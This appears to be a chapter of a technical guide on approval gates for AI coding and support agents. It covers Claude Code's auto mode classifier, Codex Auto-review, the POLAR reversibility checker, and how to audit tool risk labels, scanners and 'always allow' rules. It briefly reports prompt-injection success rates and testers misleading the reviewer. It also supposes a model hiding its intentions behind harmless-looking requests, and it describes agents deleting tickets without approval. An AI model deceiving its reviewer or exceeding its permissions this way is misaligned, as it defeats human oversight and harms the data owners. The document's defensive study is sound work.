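The survey measures what people say they do. Approving a command without close review also isn't the same as approving a harmful one. The researchers recruited through social media and a paid survey site, and didn't try to represent all developers. They discarded 380 of 583 responses, mostly for being suspiciously fast. Still, the answers fit Anthropic's experiment and come from people with no stake in auto mode.

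In the survey, developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed in a file, were less likely to approve four kinds of sensitive action without careful review. The survey can't show that inspecting diffs caused this, but it supports stating an action's concrete effects in the approval prompt, since "Delete 300 tickets" is easier to judge than a database query.

This does not mean a model should replace a careful reviewer. When Anthropic launched auto mode, it acknowledged that the mode was arguably a step back for someone who checks every action properly, and in August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The company handling ten refunds a day could likewise have a model judge routine calls and a person approve the refunds.

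### Changes since the first tests

Auto mode has changed since Anthropic published the 0.4%, 17% and 5.7% figures, and the August report gives no new results for those tests. The original classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. By August, the classifier could detect whether a project contained unsaved changes before a command that might discard them, and whether code was going to a public or private destination. Anthropic also designed it never to approve data leaks, even at the user's request.

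Far more people now depend on it. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode, already the default in Claude Code on the Pro, Max and Team plans, would also become the default in most Claude apps on those plans. Unattended runs and agents built with Anthropic's development kit still start in manual mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*.

Customers can change the classifier's rules, so they can also label something safe by mistake. If a company writes its own list of blocks without including a marker that keeps the defaults, its list replaces the built-in one, which can silently remove the blocks on force-pushes and production deployments. A developer's personal exception can also override some of the company's blocks. But Anthropic ignores classifier rules stored in a project's own folder, because anyone who supplied the project could otherwise add exceptions for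 themselves.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses a sandbox to decide which actions need a judgement. Inside it, the agent can read files, edit the project and run local commands without approval. If an action needs to leave the sandbox, for example to use the network, a separate agent reviews it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI's own use:

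| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent asked the user | 3 |
| Total | 10,000 |

With manual approval, all 720 reviewed actions would have interrupted the user.

The sandbox limits the damage from unreviewed commands, which a list of safe tools can't do. A command that does more than its name suggests still can't send data over the network, but it can delete the project's files without going to the reviewer. *Shall We Approve?* left Codex out of its comparison because most of the harms in its tasks wouldn't reach Codex's reviewer in the default sandbox.

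OpenAI's *Auto-review* confirms that the feature changes only who answers an approval request, not the sandbox or its limits. The reviewer has instructions to block searches for credentials, transfers of private data to untrusted destinations, lasting damage to security settings and destructive actions likely to be irreversible. Companies and individual users can customize this policy.

OpenAI's tests resemble Anthropic's but measure different things. The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It also denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections in three categories, but only 90.2% when the researchers counted all categories, including destructive deletions. The researchers say most of the additional misses weren't serious. The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. Inattentive users may have approved some of the other 0.9% when the reviewer was right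 to deny them, so that figure isn't a false-alarm rate.

The only direct comparison comes from the Trajectory Labs evaluation that Anthropic commissioned. Planted instructions succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against Codex with Auto-review and in none against Claude Code with auto mode. Nearly all of this difference comes from the models that run the tasks, since planted instructions succeeded in an average of only 0.09% of attempts against Claude models without any permission checks. Auto-review made a larger difference than auto mode, lowering the rate for Codex from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published these results.

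Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and don't expect such a system to provide firm guarantees. A model hiding its intentions could also make a request that looks harmless, or act inside the sandbox.

### Checking whether an action can be undone

A model that judges consent can misread what the user wanted. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, ask instead whether an action can be undone. Their program answers from written rules and makes no extra model calls:

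1. In advance, a person records how to reverse each tool that changes something, and what the reversal would lose.
2. When the agent proposes a call, the program looks for steps that would undo it, given the current state of the data.
3. It scores each step from 0 to 1 and gives the whole sequence the score of its weakest step.
4. It refuses the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80.

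An exact reversal scores *w*, the person's confidence in the rule. A reversal that loses something scores *w* × (1 − *l*), where *l* is the size of the loss. Suppose the company is 95% confident that it can reverse a refund and sets the loss at 0.1. The score is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so the refund goes ahead. With a loss of 0.3, the score is 0.665 and the program blocks it. An email scores 0 because nobody can unsend it.

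The researchers tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Average task reward, a score for completing the task correctly, rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on the airline tasks, but five did worse on the shop tasks, one by 0.24 points. The program often refused shop customers' reasonable requests to return or exchange delivered goods.

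Even the airline gains may have little to do with finding ways to undo an action. In a separate test with one model, the researchers removed so many rules that the program refused almost every change. Reward rose by 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full version. A weak agent may do better on these tasks when it changes less. The researchers also had no independent labels for which refused calls were harmful, so they can't tell how much harm POLAR prevented.

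Whether an action can be undone doesn't depend on whether the user wanted it. For example, a refund may be irreversible even though the customer is owed it, and tickets that an agent deleted without permission may be recoverable from a backup. The company could use POLAR's score to decide which calls need a person's approval, since mistakes about calls that are hard to undo do the most lasting damage. POLAR has a mode that does this by asking the user for confirmation, but the researchers withheld its results because their records conflicted.

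POLAR also depends on accurate labels, because its rules for reversing each tool's actions are another kind of risk label that somebody has to write and check. If the entry for `issue_refund` leaves out a case in which the company can't get the money back, the program can approve a refund in that case.

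## Auditing the labels

Risk labels, allow rules and POLAR's reversal rules can all be wrong. Since false safes produce no prompts, somebody has to go looking for them. The audit takes seven steps:

1. Fix the written definition of each class.
2. List every tool, allowlist entry and user rule that lets a call run automatically.
3. Draw a random sample from the safe class, and add all the most powerful tools.
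4. Have two people label these tools without seeing the existing labels or each other's answers.
5. Settle disagreements by reading the code or running the tool in a test environment.
6. Correct the wrong labels and whatever caused them.
7. Search past logs for calls that should have gone through a check.

The support company has 19 tools, including the delivery firm's 11, so it can check them all instead of sampling. Sampling is for organizations with hundreds or thousands of tools.

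### Definitions, the list and the blind labels

The audit starts with the definitions because changing them partway through makes the results useless. If the reviewers decide halfway through that home addresses are sensitive, nobody can tell whether an old label was wrong or the definition changed.

The list should come from what the hosts and servers offer, since other records may be incomplete. The program that Yao and colleagues used to search source code missed many destructive tools, often because a framework registered them indirectly or the code generated them from a table. Asking each running server for its tool list avoids this problem. Auditors can then find gaps in the list by checking the logs for calls that ran without approval through an unlisted tool or rule. Rules that staff have written on their own machines are the easiest to overlook.

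The reviewers work without the old labels because a person who sees "safe" beside a tool may look only for reasons to agree. An, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a similar procedure in *Rethinking MCP Security* to check alerts from security scanners. Two reviewers judged each alert independently, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, and a third settled the disagreements. In a label audit, the third reviewer should rely on the code or a test run, because a misleading description can fool the third reviewer as easily as the first two.

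Two independent reviews also give a rough estimate of how many false safes both reviewers missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 8, the other finds 6, and 4 are on both lists, so together they have found 10. The second reviewer found half of the first one's 8, which suggests that they find about half of all false safes. Their 6 would then be half of a total of about 12, leaving about 2 undiscovered. This assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely to miss a false safe if the first one missed it. In practice they probably are, so the true number is likely to be higher.

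### Why overall accuracy misleads

Suppose a catalogue has 1,000 tools, 50 of them sensitive. One labeller marks every tool as safe. A second labeller catches most of the sensitive tools but also marks 60 harmless ones as sensitive.

| | First labeller | Second labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive tools labelled risky | 0 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Harmless tools labelled safe | 950 of 950 | 890 of 950 |
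| Overall accuracy | 95% | 93.5% |
| Share of safe labels that are wrong | 5% | 0.6% |

The first labeller has the higher accuracy but misses every sensitive tool. Harmless tools are so common in this catalogue that labelling them correctly is enough to make its accuracy high.

An audit should report the share of sensitive tools that are correctly labelled risky and the share of safe labels that are wrong. Neither is enough alone. Even if only 5% of safe labels are wrong, those errors could include every sensitive tool, and all of them would run without approval. Auditors can estimate the second share from a sample of tools labelled safe, but to calculate the first they also need to know how many of the tools labelled risky are really sensitive.

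### How many safe labels to check

Let *p* be the share of safe labels that are wrong. If the auditors check *n* of them at random, the chance of finding no errors is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If the auditors check 60 labels and find no errors, the bound is 4.9%. To get a bound of 1%, they need to check 299 labels and find no errors (*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, rounded up). Dividing 3 by the number of labels gives nearly the same bounds. The table assumes that each of the two reviewers spends half an hour on each tool.

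| Safe labels checked | Bound if none is wrong | Bound if one is wrong | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 60 hours |
| 149 | 2.0% | 3.1% | 149 hours |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 299 hours |

If a catalogue has 950 safe labels and a check of 60 finds no errors, up to about 46 of the labels could still be wrong, which is weak reassurance for 60 hours of work. But a sample of 60 is good at detecting a high error rate. If 5% of the labels are wrong, as with the first labeller above, the sample will contain at least one error about 95% of the time.

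Checking a sample also leaves most of the errors uncorrected. If 2 of the 60 sampled labels are wrong, the best estimate is that about 32 of all 950 are wrong. Correcting those two leaves about 30, so the auditors have to check the rest or find out what the errors have in common and search for other labels with the same problem.

The arithmetic works only if every safe label is equally likely to be selected. Tools that are easy to find or well documented may also have better labels. For example, *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that 58.8% of 2,766 tools on randomly chosen servers had no annotations, compared with 41.5% in an earlier, curated set.

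The auditors should also draw individual tools rather than whole servers, because sixty tools from three servers may reflect little more than three developers' habits. In the same random draw, 72 servers had annotations on every tool and 122 had them on none.

### Why every powerful tool needs checking

A random sample of 60 tools from 950 has only a 6% chance of including any particular tool. If `run_command` were wrongly labelled safe, the audit would probably miss it and might find no errors at all. The bound only limits the number of wrong labels, and a single wrong label on a tool that runs code can let an agent bypass the approval required for other tools.

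Auditors should check every tool that can run code or free-form queries, change permission settings, use an administrator's credentials, move money or send data to any address. They should report these results separately, because adding hand-picked tools to the random sample would distort its error rate.

Checking the tools that run code is usually manageable. An and colleagues sorted about 370,000 tools by what they can do, and 6.7% ran commands, scripts or database queries. At that rate, a catalogue of 1,000 tools would have about 67 such tools. Tools that send data out made up another 21%, so checking those as well would be a much larger job.

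A language model did this sorting from names, descriptions and input schemas. It agreed with people on 96% of a sample of 100, but it could still have missed a powerful tool with a harmless-sounding description. Auditors should select powerful tools by their credentials and schemas instead of their names. `run_report` meets both criteria because it uses an account with write access and accepts free text.

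### Tests with known answers

If two reviewers find no errors, the labels may be right or the reviewers may have missed the errors. To find out which, someone other than the reviewers can insert tools known to be mislabelled and count how many the reviewers catch.

Suppose the auditors add 20 sensitive tools wrongly labelled safe to the sample, and the reviewers catch 18. The catch rate is 90%, although with so few tests the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. If *p* is the share of safe labels that are wrong and reviewers catch a share *c* of those errors, a sample with no errors found limits only *p* × *c*. The upper bound on *p* is therefore the original bound divided by *c*. When reviewers find no errors in 60 labels, a 90% catch rate raises the bound from 4.9% to 5.4%, and a 50% catch rate raises it to 9.7%.

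The inserted tools have to be as hard to label as the real ones. A tool called `delete_everything` is too obvious to test a reviewer. Good examples are a "report" tool that accepts any query, a tool that writes only through an external library, and a read tool whose account can also write. When Yao and colleagues altered tools to test their own labelling, they made some of the changes in shared or helper code, where a reviewer who read only the tool's registration would miss them. The set should also include harmless tools, because otherwise a reviewer who labels everything risky would get a perfect score. The inserted tools should go in a copy of the catalogue so that no agent can call them.

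Programs can be tested the same way. For *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), researchers built 120 harmful servers, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack. One scanner, mcp-scan, detected four of the 120 servers.

### Eight scanners on 37,288 servers

An and colleagues tested scanners on a much larger scale. They collected 64,611 distinct MCP servers from ten catalogues and used language-model agents to build and start them. They counted a server as working if it completed a real exchange and returned a valid list of tools, and 37,288 did. The researchers then ran eight popular scanners with default settings on these working servers, testing the two modes of one scanner, A.I.G, separately.

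To check the results, they examined the alerts for 100 flagged servers and accepted an alert only if they could show unsafe behaviour or a reachable path to it. They also counted how many of 38 servers with publicly recorded vulnerabilities each scanner detected.

| Scanner | Servers flagged | Sampled alerts confirmed | Known vulnerable servers detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Scan | 45.9% | 22 of 78 | 16 of 32 |
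| A.I.G (reads code) | 43.3% | 49 of 86 | 16 of 34 |
| A.I.G (calls tools) | 61.0% | 13 of 125 | 2 of 34 |
| MCP-Scanner | 26.5% | 17 of 69 | 7 of 33 |
| MCPScan | 80.0% | 56 of 123 | 26 of 35 |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 0.5% | 57 of 77 | 0 of 26 |
| mcp-gateway | 2.6% | 31 of 32 | 0 of 35 |
| nova-proximity | 8.8% | 19 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
| mcp-armor | 40.6% | 12 of 59 | 4 of 21 |

The totals in the last column differ because each scanner could process only some of the 38 servers and looks for only some kinds of vulnerability.

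On average, the researchers confirmed 45.5% of a scanner's alerts, and a scanner detected 24.2% of the known cases. These averages weight every row equally. Pooling all the alerts and all the known cases gives 40% and 28%.

A company that judged scanners only by the accuracy of their alerts would choose mcp-gateway. 31 of its 32 alerts were correct, but it detected none of the 35 known cases. MCPScan detected the most, but it flagged so many servers that its flags hardly narrow the search. Flagging 80% of servers at random would catch about 28 of the 35 cases.

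At least one scanner flagged 96.9% of the servers, but no server was flagged by all eight. To measure the overlap between two scanners, the researchers divided the number of servers that both flagged by the number that either flagged. The average overlap was 15.7% and the highest was 47.8%. Part of this disagreement arises because some scanners flag far more servers than others. If one scanner flags 0.5% of servers and another flags 80%, their overlap can't reach 1% even if the second flags every server that the first does. Agreement was lower still on particular kinds of risk, at 3% to 6%.

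Scanners that read only descriptions and schemas missed flaws in the code. Some reported leaked credentials because of a field called "token" that only accepted input. Scanners that called the tools often made too few useful calls, and sometimes treated a failed test as evidence of a risk.

The scanners look for security flaws, so these results don't measure how well they find sensitive tools wrongly labelled safe. A well-written deletion tool may have no flaw and still be sensitive. The researchers also rejected alerts based only on a tool's broad capabilities, though some of those alerts would have been useful to a person setting labels. The known cases came from only ten vulnerabilities, and newer versions of the scanners may do better. An alert is a good reason to review a tool sooner, but a scan that finds nothing isn't enough reason to label the tool safe.

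### Correcting labels and searching the logs

A corrected label can become wrong again if its cause remains. The cause also tells the auditors where to look for similar errors.

| Cause of the wrong label | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Somebody went by the tool's name | A "reading" tool accepts free text or uses an account that can write |
| The description leaves out a change to stored data | A test run changes something that the description doesn't mention |
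| A developer used a template or left the default | Nearly every tool on the server has the same annotations |
| The class definition is vague | Reviewers keep disagreeing about the same kind of tool |
| One label covers harmless and harmful arguments | The log shows both reads and writes through one tool |
| Somebody judged each tool on its own | An outward call ran unchecked after the agent had read private data and strangers' text |
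| An allow rule is too broad | Commands that nobody had in mind match the rule |
| Two tools share a name | Calls to the same name go to different servers |
| The code changed after the review | The version or stored fingerprint no longer matches |
| Somebody widened the credentials | The account's current permissions exceed those on record |

Identical annotations on a server's tools are worth checking, but they don't prove an error, since the server may offer ten similar tools that read data. They are also common. In the census by Trofimov and Novikov, the most frequent combination of annotations on a server typically covered 79.4% of its tools.

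When a server has a wrong label, its copies need correcting too, because servers that share code probably share the error. An and colleagues found that 28.3% of the distinct servers they studied were forks, copies or mirrors of others, and one template appeared 537 times.

The auditors search the logs for each tool they have moved from safe to risky. They list the calls made to it while it was wrongly labelled, find those that changed, exposed or sent something, and repair what they can. For `run_report`, they would look for queries that deleted or updated rows, and for queries that read customers' details.

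If the host's log records only each tool's name and the time, an auditor can't tell from it which calls did harm, but the database may keep its own log. Filtering the whole log for signs of a write and then reading the matches is better than sampling, because 100,000 calls could include nearly 1,000 harmful ones even if a sample of 299 contained none.

The auditors should also search for calls to correctly labelled risky tools that ran with no recorded approval. Those calls point to a fault in the gate, which changing the labels won't fix.

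### When to label a tool again

An audit covers the tools as they were on the day it was done. Five events should trigger a new review of the affected labels, even if the next full audit is months away.

| Trigger | What to check again |
|---|---|
| New version of a tool | The code, including the libraries it calls, and the test run |
| Changed description, input schema or annotations | Whether the change reflects a change in behaviour |
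| Wider credentials | Every tool that uses them |
| New tool in the session | Combinations with the tools already there |
| New "always allow" rule | Everything that the rule matches, and the files those commands read |

New versions matter to an audit because many tools change. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, developers had modified 32.5% of the tools in servers' first versions by the latest release and removed another 22.1%.

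Pinning a version, which means refusing updates until someone has reviewed them, helps but doesn't stop a tool's behaviour from changing. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the responses of 59 tools on 16 published servers, then repeated the requests eleven times over eleven weeks with the versions pinned. The responses of seven tools changed. Three were weather tools with new content, and one was a recommendation tool for Amazon's cloud documentation. The other three changed after a reinstallation. The pinned software allowed a range of versions for one of its own libraries, so reinstalling it could bring in new code under the same version number. The researchers found no evidence of malice, and a different response doesn't mean that a tool has gained the ability to write data.

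The same method can monitor remote tools whose code the company can't read. The company stores requests with trusted responses, and later repeats a random selection of the requests. If a change affects a share *φ* of inputs, *m* requests will reveal it with probability 1 − (1 − *φ*)ᵐ. If *φ* is 5%, 60 requests will reveal the change about 95% of the time. The requests must be reads or go to a test copy. Legitimate changes also cause alarms. The biggest weakness is that a side effect may never appear in a response. If the delivery firm's tracking tool starts copying every query to another company, its answers won't change.

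To detect changed descriptions, the gate can store a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does. According to *MCP-38* (2026), current hosts don't alert users when a tool's definition changes. The hash has to cover everything that affects the label. In *Deep Dive*, Dumbris (2026) acknowledges that MCPProxy, a program that sits between agents and servers, left annotations out of its hash, so a server could change a tool from read-only to destructive without triggering a new review. Dumbris said there were plans to add annotations to the hash.

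Rechecking only the servers that have changed most in the past would miss most later changes, according to a study of 89 days of records from the official MCP registry (Bharti, 2026, *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*). A server whose description had changed before was almost five times as likely as others to change again, but only 5% of servers had any such history. Rechecking the top 5% caught about 20% of the later description changes on servers already in the registry, and about 10% when the count included new arrivals. Bharti recommends reviewing a description whenever its hash changes and periodically checking the whole catalogue. The data cover the short summaries of servers in the registry, not the descriptions of individual tools, so the rates may not carry over, though the case for hashing doesn't depend on them.

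A hash of the tool's definition won't change when an administrator widens the tool's credentials, so the company needs to separately compare the account's current permissions with those on record. The hash also won't change when somebody connects another tool, and the Model Context Protocol project points out that some tools are risky only in combination. Adding a tool that can send data out should trigger a review of every tool that runs without approval and reads private data or strangers' text.

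"Always allow" rules need review when somebody writes them and again afterwards. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) explains that in two coding agents, these rules match the text of a command and ignore the files it reads. An approved deployment command can therefore do something new after somebody edits a settings file. In the history of 20 public code projects, 542 saved changes altered a file that an approved operation reads. In 296 of them (54.6%), the file that a person would have approved stayed the same. Hossen chose projects in which one file relies on others, so the share would be lower for simpler commands.

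Hossen proposes tying each approval to a hash of every file the operation reads. In these projects, about one in ten saved changes would have required a new approval. Listing those files is the hard part. When Hossen asked coding agents to list them, the lists included every necessary file in 59 of 62 runs, but two of the other three left out all the files that defined the deployment. The list should therefore come from the deployment program's record of its inputs, or from a record the project maintains.

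### A sample record for `run_report`

The record should show a later reviewer exactly what the auditors judged and why. In this hypothetical record, the agent ran 200 counts and one deletion a week.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool | `run_report`, on the company's own server |
| Reviewed | 30 November 2026, version 1.4, with a hash of the name, description, schema and annotations |
| Old label | Safe, based on the tool's name |
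| Blind labels | First reviewer: risky. Second reviewer: safe |
| Settled by | The code passes any query to the database, and a test deletion removed rows |
| Credentials | The account can read and write every table, confirmed in the database on the same day |
| New label | Risky |
| Similar tools to check | Every tool labelled by the same employee, and every tool that accepts a free-text query |
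| Past calls | 2,613 in 13 weeks, including 13 deletions that ran without approval |
| Repairs | Restore the deleted tickets, and move counts to `count_tickets` with a read-only account |
| Still unknown | Whether other programs act on changes to the tables |
| Review again | After any of the five triggers, or at the next full audit |

The second reviewer's mistake stays in the record because it shows that the description can still mislead people. Rewriting the description to say that the tool can change data would help both the next reviewer and the agent, which also reads it.

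The stored hash works only if the later check prepares the text the same way. Bharti's system removed surrounding spaces before hashing, but a later comparison did not, so it wrongly reported 34 of 781 records as out of date.
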